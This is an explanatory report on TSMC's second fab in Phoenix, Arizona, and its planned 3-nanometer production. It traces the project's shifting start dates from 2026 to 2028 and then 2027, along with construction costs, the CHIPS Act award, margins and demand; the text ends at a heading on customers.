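# TSMC Arizona's Second Fab and Its Planned 3nm Production

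## The December 2022 announcement and how a chip factory is brought into production

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is equipping its second factory, or fab, in Phoenix, Arizona, to make chips with its 3-nanometer process. The trade press also calls the factory Fab 21 phase 2. TSMC completed the building in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language transcript of TSMC's earnings call, shows that the company was moving production machines in by October 2026. In early December 2026, EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) still gave the third quarter of 2027 as the target for 3-nanometer output.

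TSMC first gave 2026 as the date for this plant and has changed it more than once since. A chip factory goes through many stages before customers can buy its chips, and how much a change matters depends on which stage it affects.

### Foundries, wafers and nodes

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design. In 2022 it made 12,698 different products for 532 customers. It has worked this way since 1987 and sells no chips under its own name, so it "never competes with its customers", according to its 2022 annual report. A new TSMC fab therefore has nothing to sell until a customer such as Apple, AMD or Nvidia decides to have a design made there.

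Fabs count their output in wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across. Machines build circuits on each wafer layer by layer, projecting a pattern with light, etching material away, and adding impurities that change how the silicon conducts. The finished wafer is then ready to be cut into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. The share of dies that work is called the yield. A capacity figure in wafers can mislead because two fabs with different yields can process the same number of wafers but ship very different numbers of chips.

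A node is a named generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N4, N3 and N2. The numbers are labels, and the "3" in N3 does not correspond to any measured feature. The gates of neighboring N3 transistors, for example, are 45 nanometers apart.

The first Arizona fab runs N4, a refined member of the N5 family. N3 is the next full generation, and TSMC plans N2 and its successor A16 for the third fab. N4 and N3 both use FinFET transistors. In a FinFET, current flows through an upright fin of silicon, and the gate that switches the current wraps around three sides of the fin. By N3, designers had little left to gain from taller fins or fewer fins per transistor, and N3 is TSMC's last FinFET node, as the industry site SemiWiki notes. N2 replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets. The gate surrounds each sheet, which gives it better control of the current.

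TSMC has published figures for two versions of the 3-nanometer process, the original N3 and the later N3E, each against its original 5-nanometer process, N5:

| Compared with N5 | N3 (TSMC, 2020) | N3E (TSMC, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the same power | 10–15% higher | 10–15% higher |
| Power at the same speed | 25–30% lower | 30–35% lower |
| Density of logic circuits | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |

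A real chip gains less density than the last row suggests, because processors also carry a lot of on-chip memory, and memory cells barely shrank. In 2020, TSMC projected that N3 would pack these cells 20% more densely than N5. In December 2022, it disclosed that the N3 cell was about 5% smaller than the N5 cell and that the N3E cell was no smaller. TSMC estimated that a whole chip on N3E would be 1.3 times as dense as one on N5.

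N4 is already an improvement on N5, so the step from the first Arizona fab to the second is somewhat smaller than these figures imply. It is still a full generation, and a customer cannot move an N4 design to an N3 line without reworking it.

### From groundbreaking to sales

Construction starts with the shell: foundations, frame, roof and outer walls. Because the machines inside must align each layer of a chip with the one below to within nanometers, builders may sink deep piles or fit dampers to protect the machines from vibration. Anton Shilov, writing for the hardware site AnandTech, estimated from the usual pace of such projects that the second fab's shell would take until early 2024, a little over a year after work began (Shilov (2022), in *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*).

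Crews then turn the shell into a cleanroom, where filters remove nearly all dust, because a speck can ruin a circuit far smaller than itself. They install power, plumbing and ventilation, and below the cleanroom they fit out a service floor with the pumps, tanks and pipes that carry process gases, chemicals and ultrapure water. Tom's Hardware describes a further check, called environmental qualification, to confirm that temperature, pressure and humidity hold steady before any production machine comes in. This work can take months, and its progress isn't visible from outside. TSMC finished construction of the second fab in 2025, but the first machines were not due until July–September 2026, according to the Nikkei sources cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025).

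Tool move-in follows ("tools" are production machines). A modern fab holds several hundred tools. The most expensive, the scanners that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, can cost around $340 million each. According to Tom's Hardware, installing and tuning one tool takes hours to days, though the most complex machines need longer. Equipping the whole fab takes far longer, because a wafer passes through many kinds of tool in a fixed order and cannot be completed if one kind is missing.

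Once a full set of tools is in place, engineers begin line qualification. They run test wafers through the entire sequence, measure the results, adjust the machines and repeat. This is slow because a wafer at these nodes spends weeks or months in the line, and a fault introduced early may show up only at the end. The engineers are aiming for a yield that is high enough, and steady enough from week to week, for commercial production.

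According to GeekRadar, each customer must then qualify its own designs on the new line, even when TSMC already runs the same process elsewhere. A company that buys N3 chips from Taiwan, for example, has to test chips from Phoenix to check that they perform the same way and last as long.

Volume production, the regular output of customers' chips, begins only after this. Nikkei estimates, according to TrendForce, that qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year once the tools are installed. Asked about a rival's plan to build its own fab, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. The two estimates may not conflict, because "ramp" can mean the period until first sales or until the fab reaches full capacity, and Wei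 did not define it.

The first Arizona fab offers a check on both. Its first tools arrived around the start of December 2022, and it has been in volume production since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. Getting from first tools to regular output took about two years, on a process TSMC already knew well. In early 2025 the fab was still processing only roughly 10,000 wafers a month, a third of what TSMC planned for it. The second fab will also need time after its start date to reach full output.

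### From one fab to two

TSMC chose Phoenix in May 2020 as the site for a single fab. It planned to spend $12 billion on the project between 2021 and 2029 and to process 20,000 wafers a month, making 5-nanometer chips, starting in 2024. The fab was modest in size by TSMC's standards, but it departed from the company's practice of using older technology in its American plants. TSMC now lists the investment as $265 billion on its Arizona page.

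The first large step in that growth came on 6 December 2022, when TSMC announced the second fab at a ceremony on the site marking the arrival of the first batch of tools for the first. It said construction of the second fab had already started. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, presided with the chairman, Mark Liu, and Wei. President Joe Biden attended, as did Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Arizona governor Doug Ducey and Phoenix mayor Kate Gallego. The chief executives of three of TSMC's most important customers also came: Tim Cook of Apple, Lisa Su of AMD and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Six machines were on display from suppliers that any such fab depends on, including ASML, the Dutch maker of extreme ultraviolet scanners, and Applied Materials of California.

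In its press release that day, TSMC (2022) said that the first fab would begin N4 production in 2024 and the second would begin 3-nanometer production in 2026. TSMC would invest about $40 billion in the two fabs. Once complete, they would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, for use in products worth over $40 billion. TSMC expected the project to create 10,000 high-tech jobs, including 4,500 at TSMC itself. More than 10,000 construction workers had already helped build the site. TSMC also planned a water reclamation plant that would nearly eliminate the site's liquid waste discharge.

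TSMC said the second fab would begin production in 2026 but gave no year for reaching full output. The figure of 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month, covered both fabs "when complete", and TSMC did not say how the total would divide between them. If the first fab kept to the 20,000 a month of the 2020 plan, the second would supply about 30,000, as Shilov calculated. But Shilov also reported a capacity of around 30,000 for the first fab, which would leave only about 20,000 for the second. The December 2022 announcement therefore supports only a range of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for the second fab.

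At full output, the two Arizona fabs would have added about 4% to TSMC's capacity, which was more than 15 million wafers in 2022 (counting smaller wafers as fractions of a 300 mm one). Much of that capacity was on older nodes, however, and the Arizona wafers would be worth a good deal more apiece. Shilov, citing Reuters, put TSMC's expected revenue from the two fabs at roughly $10 billion a year, or nearly $17,000 per wafer. TSMC's customers and the companies that finish and assemble the goods would add the rest of the products' $40 billion value.

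### Why TSMC and Washington wanted it

Wei said TSMC was building a semiconductor ecosystem in the United States "in order to better serve our customers". Liu stressed that the site would have the most advanced process technology in the country. Su said that AMD expected to be a significant user of the Arizona fabs and that the industry needed a resilient supply chain spread over more than one region.

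The Biden administration also argued that the investment would make the chip supply more secure. Chip shortages had disrupted manufacturing since 2020, and tension between the United States and China made dependence on factories in Taiwan look more dangerous. Biden went to Phoenix to make this case four months after he signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside public money for chip factories in the United States.

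The second fab might reduce the dependence less than the ceremony suggested. Liu's claim was about the most advanced process in the United States, and TSMC did not intend Arizona to be its most advanced site. It announced volume production of N3 in Taiwan on 29 December 2022, three weeks after the ceremony, so the process would be more than three years old when the second fab was due to open. N2 was to start in Taiwan in the second half of 2025, ahead of the Arizona fab, and it did. TSMC prefers to bring up each new node in Taiwan because the work needs close contact with its research teams there, a practice Wei restated in the April 2026 call. Shilov concluded that the second fab would technically be a trailing-edge plant on the day it opened. He did not think this would hurt it much, since plenty of products do not need the newest node, and he expected TSMC to find customers for American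 N3 capacity easily.

Chang had reason to be wary of the project. TSMC had opened an American fab, WaferTech in Washington State, in the 1990s, expecting costs close to Taiwan's. He later called its early years "a series of ugly surprises", according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that TSMC needed four years to get the fab running normally and that even then WaferTech's profit margin on identical products stayed 20–25% below that of the Taiwanese fabs. Building in Arizona also turned out to be expensive.

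The 2026 date was ambitious but plausible. Wei later gave a rule of thumb of three to five years from the start of construction to the end of the ramp, so a fab begun in late 2022 would finish ramping between late 2025 and late 2027. Shilov also estimated 2026, with the shell complete in early 2024 and about two more years to equip it. Neither estimate left much room for problems with the building, which TSMC did not complete until 2025.

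## Delay to 2028, construction costs and the CHIPS Act award, 2023–2024

In January 2023, a month after the ceremony in Phoenix, TSMC still expected the second fab to start production in 2026. The first setback came in July 2023, when Mark Liu told analysts that N4 production in the neighboring first fab would slip from 2024 to 2025. He said in TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that crews had reached the stage of installing the most advanced equipment, and Arizona had too few workers with the specialized skills to do it. TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. Liu called the schedule TSMC had followed since breaking ground in April 2021 "aggressive".

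His prepared remarks that day included no new date for the second fab. TSMC gave one six months later, in response to an analyst's question.

### Liu's answer in January 2024

On TSMC's call of 18 January 2024, Randy Abrams of UBS asked whether 3-nanometer production would still follow the first fab by two years, which would have meant 2027. Liu replied that TSMC was currently planning for 2027 or 2028, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd*. He said the shell was under construction, but TSMC was still discussing which process to put in it, and the choice depended partly on how much the US government offered in incentives. He added that what TSMC installs in an overseas fab depends on what customers in the area want at the time, "so nothing is definitive".

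Liu gave two reasons, incentives and customer demand, but applied them only to the choice of process, not to the date. The date is hard to separate from that choice, though, because TSMC cannot order a complete set of tools for a line until it knows what the line will make.

Liu did not mention skilled labor, the reason he had given for the first fab's delay. A shortage could well have delayed the second fab too, since the same specialists would have to equip both. But by January TSMC had signed an agreement with the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council on training, site safety and local hiring, and Liu said the first fab was on track for the first half of 2025. The first fab had slipped by only about a year, so keeping the two fabs two years apart would explain moving the second to 2027 but not to 2028.

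There was also plenty of demand for N3 overall. On the same call, TSMC forecast that its N3 revenue would more than triple in 2024. It was adding N3 capacity in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and planned to use some of its N5 tools for N3 as well. It was still unclear how much of it customers would want from Arizona, where it would cost more to make. TSMC had also had a poor 2023. Its revenue fell 8.7% in dollar terms, and it spent $30.4 billion on plant and equipment, less than the $32–36 billion it had budgeted. The company did not link these cuts to Arizona, but they are unlikely to have made it more eager to rush an expensive fab.

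Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, offer other explanations for TSMC's slow progress in the United States. They estimate that American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, partly because Taiwan caps the time officials may spend on certain approvals. They also note that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no plant in Arizona. They doubt the company's claim that customers drive its overseas expansion. In their view, the "customers" are governments that want to spread their geopolitical risk.

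Liu's remark about incentives fits that last point fairly well. Permits are a weaker explanation for this delay. TSMC placed the last steel beam on the second fab in February 2024, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Arizona and U.S. Department of Commerce Announce Up To $6.6 Billion* (2024). Shilov had expected the shell to be ready at about that time, so the building was probably some months behind his estimate when Liu postponed production by one to two years. Most of the delay concerned work that had not yet begun. TSMC did not finish the building until 2025, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that time was due to difficulties and how much to a deliberately slower pace.

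### The planned process changes twice

In April 2024, the Commerce Department and TSMC signed a preliminary agreement for a $6.6 billion subsidy. TSMC would add a third fab and raise its planned investment from $40 billion to more than $65 billion. Shepardson and Kelly (2024), in *TSMC wins $6.6 billion US subsidy for Arizona chip production*, reported for Reuters that the second fab would make 2-nanometer chips and probably begin production in 2028.

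TSMC still planned to make 3-nanometer chips at the second fab. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC*, the fab would make 2-nanometer chips "in addition to previously announced plans to produce 3nm process technologies". The third fab would use 2-nanometer or more advanced processes, depending on demand.

The agreement was not binding, and the Commerce Department warned that the final terms might differ. The terms did change in the final award of November 2024, which lists only 3-nanometer technology for the second fab, with production due to begin in 2028. The department's summary of the award assigns both N2 and A16 to the third fab, which was to start by the end of the decade.

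| Date of statement | Process planned for the second fab | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 3 nm | 2026 |
| January 2024 | Undecided | 2027 or 2028 |
| April 2024 | 3 nm and 2 nm | 2028 |
| November 2024 | 3 nm | 2028 |

The department gave no reason for the change when it announced the award. The reason may have been partly practical, because N2's nanosheet transistors need manufacturing steps that FinFETs do not, and a fab that runs only N3 is simpler to equip. In return, the government got a commitment from TSMC in November to make A16, its most advanced technology, in Arizona. In April the third fab's process had still been undecided. The change would probably delay the first 2-nanometer chips made in Arizona, since TSMC would now make them in a fab it had only just added to its plans.

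### What the award paid for

The CHIPS Act award provided TSMC with up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans to support all three fabs. The grants came to about a tenth of TSMC's planned $65 billion investment, and the Commerce Department did not say how much of the money was for the second fab. The department listed a further $65 million for training workers. TSMC agreed not to buy back its own shares for five years, with some exceptions.

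TSMC also planned to claim a separate federal tax credit of up to 25% of its qualifying capital spending. The credit could easily be worth more than the grants, since it would come to about $8 billion even if only half of the $65 billion qualified at the full rate.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*, the government would pay the grants toward TSMC's capital spending as the company completed construction, production and commercial milestones. The loans would cover money TSMC had invested in plant and equipment. Because some milestones involved production, TSMC would presumably have received only part of the grant money for a finished but empty building. The announcement did not give the amount tied to each milestone, so it is unclear how much a late start at the second fab would have cost TSMC.

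Milestones encourage a company to finish what it starts, but also to promise only dates it is sure it can meet. The award did not make up any of the time lost since 2022, and 2028 was the later of the two years Liu had mentioned. TSMC has since moved the start of production up to 2027.

### How much more does an Arizona chip cost?

TSMC wanted subsidies because Arizona is an expensive place to make chips. Its founder, Morris Chang, was the best-known critic of the American effort to bring chipmaking home. In an April 2022 interview for Brookings' *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* (2022), he said the effort would be "a wasteful and expensive exercise in futility", at least without a war over Taiwan. He said that tens of billions of dollars in subsidies would not be enough and that the United States no longer had the manufacturing talent.

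Chang's evidence was WaferTech, an American plant that TSMC had run for 25 years. The company had changed the plant's managers and engineers and sent people from Taiwan to help. The plant's performance improved, but the same product still cost about 50% more to make there. That November, Taiwan's Office of the President recorded Chang saying that American costs in general were "at least 50 percent higher according to experience". He did not think this ruled out moving a small part of TSMC's capacity to the United States.

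Chang's figure rightly compares the cost of one product at two plants, but it comes from a small plant running old technology. Chang said that Arizona would be bigger and much more advanced. Machines account for a larger share of costs in an advanced fab, and they cost roughly the same everywhere, so the gap may well be narrower in Arizona.

He also said that WaferTech made money, which is possible even with costs 50% higher than in Taiwan. A product that sells for $100 and costs $50 to make in Taiwan would cost $75 to make at such a plant. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, would fall from 50% to 25%, but the plant would still make a gross profit on every sale.

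In January 2023, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that constructing buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to the *Q4 FY2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Abrams, then at Credit Suisse, had estimated from TSMC's announced spending that each thousand wafers of monthly capacity would cost $800 million in Arizona and $300 million in Tainan. Huang would not say how large the overall gap was, but he said construction was the main cause. He attributed the higher construction costs to labor, permits, health and safety rules, recent inflation and learning to build in a new place.

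This covers only part of what TSMC spends on building and equipping a fab. Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* shows Jeff Su, the head of investor relations, correcting another analyst on the same call who took it to cover all of that spending. Most of the cost of an advanced fab is in its tools. The statement doesn't describe the cost of chips either, because the cost of a wafer includes materials, electricity and wages as well as the fab.

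A fivefold construction cost raises the cost of a wafer by much less than fivefold, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the building makes up 20% of a fab's cost in Taiwan and the tools 80%. If the building costs five times as much in Arizona and the tools cost the same, the total rises from 100 to 180. If half the cost of a Taiwanese wafer is depreciation, the portion of the fab's cost that TSMC charges to each year's output, then depreciation rises from 50 to 90 and the wafer costs 40% more. Even this is probably too high, because companies usually spread the cost of a building over more years than the cost of a machine. The true shares are unknown because Huang declined to divide TSMC's spending between construction and tools.

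Abrams's figures come closer to the cost of a whole fab, and they suggest that Arizona costs about 2.7 times as much for the same capacity. But he worked from two press releases that he acknowledged may not have included the same things, and his capacity figure for Tainan was his own estimate.

Other costs continue after construction. In July 2023, Liu said overseas fabs cost more at first because they are smaller, everything in the supply chain costs more, and the network of suppliers around them is immature. More fabs on the same site should help with at least the problem of size, so the second fab may lower the cost of running the first.

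In January 2023, Huang said that TSMC's prices would reflect the value of "geographic flexibility", meaning the option to buy chips made outside Taiwan. In *How Much Does Deglobalization Cost*, Xu took this as a sign that TSMC would raise its prices and that customers such as Apple and Nvidia could afford it. TSMC would not discuss its pricing, but said it could absorb the cost of its overseas fabs and still keep a long-term gross margin of at least 53%.

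### Profits and margins since 2025

By 2025 the first fab was selling chips, and its results could be compared with these predictions. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary earned NT$4.232 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter, its second profitable quarter in a row. Its profit fell to NT$41 million in the third quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times.

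A gas supply failure may explain the 99% fall in three months, which would otherwise seem to vindicate Chang. The industrial gas company Linde runs the gas plant that serves the fab, whereas in Taiwan TSMC uses its own systems. Patel and colleagues report that an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. TSMC has not published the details, and "millions" may not account for a drop of nearly $140 million, so other causes may have contributed. The accident illustrates Liu's point about immature suppliers.

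Investors cited by TrendForce expected the second fab to reduce profits next, because TSMC must start recording depreciation on the tools once they are installed, but the fab earns revenue only once production begins. The investors expected installation to finish by the middle of 2026. It was still under way in October, which suggests that much of the effect on profits is still to come.

The profits of early 2025 show that Arizona can sell chips for more than they cost to make. They don't disprove Chang's estimate, since he said WaferTech was profitable too. Grants and tax credits also reduce the cost that a fab has to recover from its customers, so a subsidized profit is weak evidence of how Arizona would compare without subsidies.

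Margin dilution is a better guide to what the expansion costs TSMC. It measures how many percentage points overseas fabs take off the company-wide gross margin. In October 2026, Huang put it at nearly 2 points for 2026 and said it would widen to 3–4 points over the next several years as more American fabs ramp up, according to 张's transcript. TSMC's gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 66.4%, far above the 53% it had promised to defend. On that quarter's revenue of $46.7 billion, 2 points come to a little over $900 million, a significant sum but one TSMC can afford.

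Dilution depends on how much lower the overseas fabs' margins are and on their share of the company's revenue. At a gross margin of 66%, a product that sells for $100 costs $34 to make. If making it in Arizona cost 50% more, or $51, the margin would fall by 17 points to 49%. If overseas fabs then brought in a tenth of TSMC's revenue (a share chosen only for illustration), they would lower the company's overall margin by 1.7 points, close to Huang's figure for 2026. So Chang may have been right about the cost of an American chip but overestimated the harm to TSMC. The expected rise to 3–4 points could come entirely from Arizona's growing share of TSMC's output, to which the second fab will add, without Arizona becoming less efficient.

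## The start date moves from 2028 to 2027, 2025–2026

The CHIPS Act award of November 2024 gave 2028 as the year the second fab would begin production. In April 2025, TSMC told investors that construction of the building was complete. On the July call, C.C. Wei said that TSMC was working to bring volume production forward by "several quarters", but he did not give a new date.

On 15 January 2026, Wei, by then chairman as well as chief executive, said that TSMC would install the tools during 2026 and now expected volume production in the second half of 2027 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He repeated that date in April. In October, he narrowed it to the third quarter and said that TSMC was moving in and installing tools, according to 张's transcript.

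| Date of statement | Speaker | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | TSMC, in a press release | 2026 |
| 18 January 2024 | Mark Liu | 2027 or 2028 |
| April 2024 | Commerce Department, preliminary award | 2028 |
| November 2024 | Commerce Department, final award | 2028 |
| July 2025 | C.C. Wei | "Several quarters" earlier, no date given |
| 15 January 2026 | C.C. Wei | Second half of 2027 |
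| 16 April 2026 | C.C. Wei | Second half of 2027 |
| October 2026 | C.C. Wei | Third quarter of 2027 |
| December 2026 | TSMC, on its Arizona web page | Second half of 2027 |

The October change was small, and most of the improvement on 2028 had come earlier. In the Chinese transcript, Wei calls the third quarter "slightly" earlier than the previous plan. He was presumably comparing it with the date he had given in January. If so, TSMC had been working toward the last quarter of 2027 and gained about three months.

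A start in the third quarter of 2027 would be two to five quarters ahead of the 2028 plan, depending on which part of 2028 TSMC meant, but still three to six quarters behind the original date of 2026. It falls within the range Liu gave in January 2024.

### Forecasts of tool move-in

Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the press gave several dates for the arrival of the production machines. The earliest came from investors whom TrendForce cited in November 2025. They expected installation to finish by mid-2026, so the first machines would have had to arrive around the start of 2026 or earlier.

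A month later, Nikkei's sources forecast, according to TrendForce, that the first machines would be moved in between July and September 2026 and that production would start in 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), published in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes on 24 July 2026, put the start of move-in later, in the fourth quarter.

Wei's October statement rules out the investors' forecast and fits Nikkei's best. He spoke about two weeks into the fourth quarter, when TSMC was already receiving and installing machines. Chen could still be right if the first machines arrived in early October. The two forecasts may also refer to different equipment. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* mentions both supporting tools and production tools, and a source who counted the supporting tools would give an earlier date than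 one who counted only the scanners.

Nikkei also reported the correct production year a month before TSMC announced it. Its sources evidently knew the plan well, which is another reason to prefer its date for the tools.

If the first tools arrived between July and the middle of October 2026, TSMC has roughly 9 to 15 months to reach volume production by its target date. The first fab took about two years. Nikkei allows up to a year for qualification once the tools are in place, and in October many of them were not. To meet the target, TSMC will have to qualify the line in less than a year or begin selling chips from a partly equipped fab. The second option is common, and the first fab also began selling chips well before it reached full capacity.

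Some things should go faster this time, because TSMC will have been making N3 chips in Taiwan for more than four and a half years by the third quarter of 2027 and has a trained workforce next door in the first fab. But Phoenix has never run N3, and machines are harder to get than they were. In July 2026, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it planned far ahead with its tool suppliers. In October he again stressed the planning but acknowledged that equipment supply was tight. Chen also expects tools to start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. TSMC would then be equipping one Phoenix fab while trying to start production in another, and it might need some of the same specialists for both.

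### TSMC adds 3-nanometer capacity worldwide

While it was speeding up the second fab, TSMC also decided to build more N3 capacity overall to meet demand from AI. In April 2026, Wei said that TSMC had not previously added capacity to a node once it had reached its target. Leading customers usually move to the next process after a few years, so a fab that opens late in a node's life risks standing partly empty. N3 seemed to be at that stage, with N2 already in volume production.

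Wei listed three fabs that day, according to TSMC's transcript. A new one in Tainan would start volume production in the first half of 2027, the second Arizona fab in the second half, and TSMC's second fab in Japan in 2028. In January, Wei had said only that the Japanese fab's technology would depend on customers' needs and market conditions, but by April TSMC planned it as a 3-nanometer fab.

In October, TSMC added a fourth, also in Tainan, which is to begin production in the first half of 2028. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that TSMC is also converting some of its 5-nanometer capacity to 3-nanometer production. Converting a line is quicker than building a fab because the tools and cleanroom already exist, but it leaves fewer wafers for customers who still want N5 or N4.

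On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, Wei described the Arizona plant as one of three "additional" 3-nanometer fabs. That description is a little generous, because TSMC had announced a 3-nanometer fab in Phoenix in 2022 and was now bringing that capacity forward. The fabs in Tainan and the choice of N3 for Japan were new.

The break with past practice cannot have caused the earlier date in Arizona, either, because Wei announced that break in April 2026, nine months after he had said that the second fab would start several quarters sooner. More likely, the same shortage led to both decisions. Because the second fab's building was finished, TSMC could respond to the shortage by installing tools there right away, while a new fab would first need a shell and a cleanroom.

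TSMC still builds fabs faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. If the latest Tainan fab keeps to its schedule, it will begin production less than two years after TSMC announced it, compared with nearly five years for the second Arizona fab. The comparison is rough, since TSMC may have started preparing the Tainan site before October and may have deliberately held back the Arizona fab for part of that time. But it suggests that TSMC would have had other ways to make more N3 wafers if Arizona had not been ready.

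### Customer demand

In January 2026, Wei said TSMC was bringing production forward "due to the strong demand from our customers". Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that American clients had urged the company to go faster. In his prepared remarks, Wei credited leading American customers only with "strong collaboration and support", and did not say which of them had asked for N3 chips from Phoenix or how many they wanted.

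Plenty of evidence points to strong demand. In January, TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026. It raised the forecast on each of its next three calls, reaching about 44% in October. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 28% in the last quarter of 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while total quarterly revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up a constant share of the total, N3 revenue grew by more than 60% in nine months. Higher prices may account for some of that growth, but prices rise most easily when supply is short.

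TSMC also spent heavily in expectation of strong demand. Its capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025, and its budget for 2026 rose in July from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Because an idle fab costs billions and a forecast costs little, this spending is better evidence of TSMC's expectations than its forecasts are. Wei said in October that TSMC had sent its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centers, to see whether its customers' customers could use the chips they were asking for.

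N3 had also become more profitable. Huang expected its gross margin to catch up with the company average in the second half of 2026. Haas Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the April call that some of the N3 tools would be fully depreciated by 2027. Huang replied that margins on a node are generally very high once its tools are depreciated. The new tools in Arizona will not reach that point for years, but these margins help explain why TSMC was willing to invest again in a process it had introduced in 2022.

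The timing also fits. Wei said in January that TSMC now has to start working with customers at least two to three years before it supplies them. A customer that wanted chips from Phoenix in late 2027 would have been discussing them with TSMC by late 2025, and TSMC first promised in July 2025 to shorten the schedule by several quarters.

### Tariffs and the trade deal

A worldwide shortage explains why TSMC wanted more N3 capacity, but it only partly explains the hurry in Arizona, where chips cost more to make. American trade policy may be another reason. In March 2025, after President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs on imported chips, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $165 billion. Four months later, Wei promised to speed up the second fab.

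In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion of US investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes it to the trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan had announced that January.

This is weak evidence about the second fab. According to TSMC, the July money is for advanced packaging and new fabs running 2-nanometer and later processes, so none of it is for a 3-nanometer plant whose building was already finished. The deal also came too late to have started the acceleration. TSMC had been working on an earlier date since at least July 2025, and Nikkei was reporting a 2027 production date a month before the deal. At most, the deal may have made TSMC more willing to commit publicly to the date.

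The threat of tariffs is harder to dismiss, because it came before TSMC changed its schedule. Wei mentioned tariffs on the January call as a risk to sales, especially of consumer goods, but gave no sign that they had affected the Arizona schedule. He said that TSMC's overseas decisions depend on customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support", and he thanked the federal, state and city governments for helping to speed up the work. *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) carries a CNBC interview in which Huang gave the same two reasons, American customers and government support, for the July investment.

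Both TSMC and the administration have an interest in how the earlier date is explained. TSMC would rather tell its shareholders that it is following its customers than that it is giving in to pressure, and the administration wants its trade policy to look successful. The two explanations also overlap. A tariff on imported chips would make chips from Phoenix more attractive to American buyers. If those buyers then asked TSMC for more of them, sooner, TSMC would be truthful in calling that customer demand.

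Demand for N3 is a better-supported reason for the earlier date than tariffs. If tariffs had been the main concern, TSMC would have had reason to hurry in Arizona and hold back in Asia. But it was bringing forward its fabs in Taiwan as well, and the 3-nanometer fabs it added in 2026 are all in Taiwan and Japan. Tariffs may well have strengthened the case for meeting some of that demand from Phoenix, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing.

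### The ceremony of 4 December 2026

Almost exactly four years after it announced the second fab, TSMC held a ceremony in Phoenix to break ground on the fifth. Trump and the city's mayor, Kate Gallego, joined TSMC's executives, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026). Lisa Su of AMD, who had also attended the 2022 ceremony, gave a speech. TSMC also dedicated a second campus south of the first. Trump said the whole expansion would cost $365 billion, but TSMC later told Reuters the figure was still $265 billion.

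The second fab was still being equipped, and every chip TSMC was making in Arizona came from the first. News reports from the day after the ceremony give two versions of the second fab's start date. EconoTimes gives the third quarter of 2027, which it took from an article it had published before the event. GeekRadar gives the second half of 2027, from TSMC's Arizona web page. Neither attributes a date to a speaker at the ceremony, so there is no good evidence that TSMC repeated the third-quarter target there.

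The third quarter is part of the second half, and TSMC may not have updated the page, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the company had become less confident since October. However, if production began in December 2027, TSMC would meet the target on its website but miss the one Wei set in October.

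## The customers, the AI chips and the packaging they need

Apple, AMD and Nvidia praised TSMC's Phoenix site at the December 2026 ceremony, but none of them mentioned the second fab in the statements reported in Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chair, said Apple was TSMC Arizona's first and largest customer. Lisa Su called AMD "a lead partner in TSMC's first Arizona fab" and looked ahead to A14, the full generation after N2. Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke about jobs and national security.

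The second fab's customers are therefore a matter of inference, and the best evidence is who buys from the first.

### Who buys chips in Phoenix

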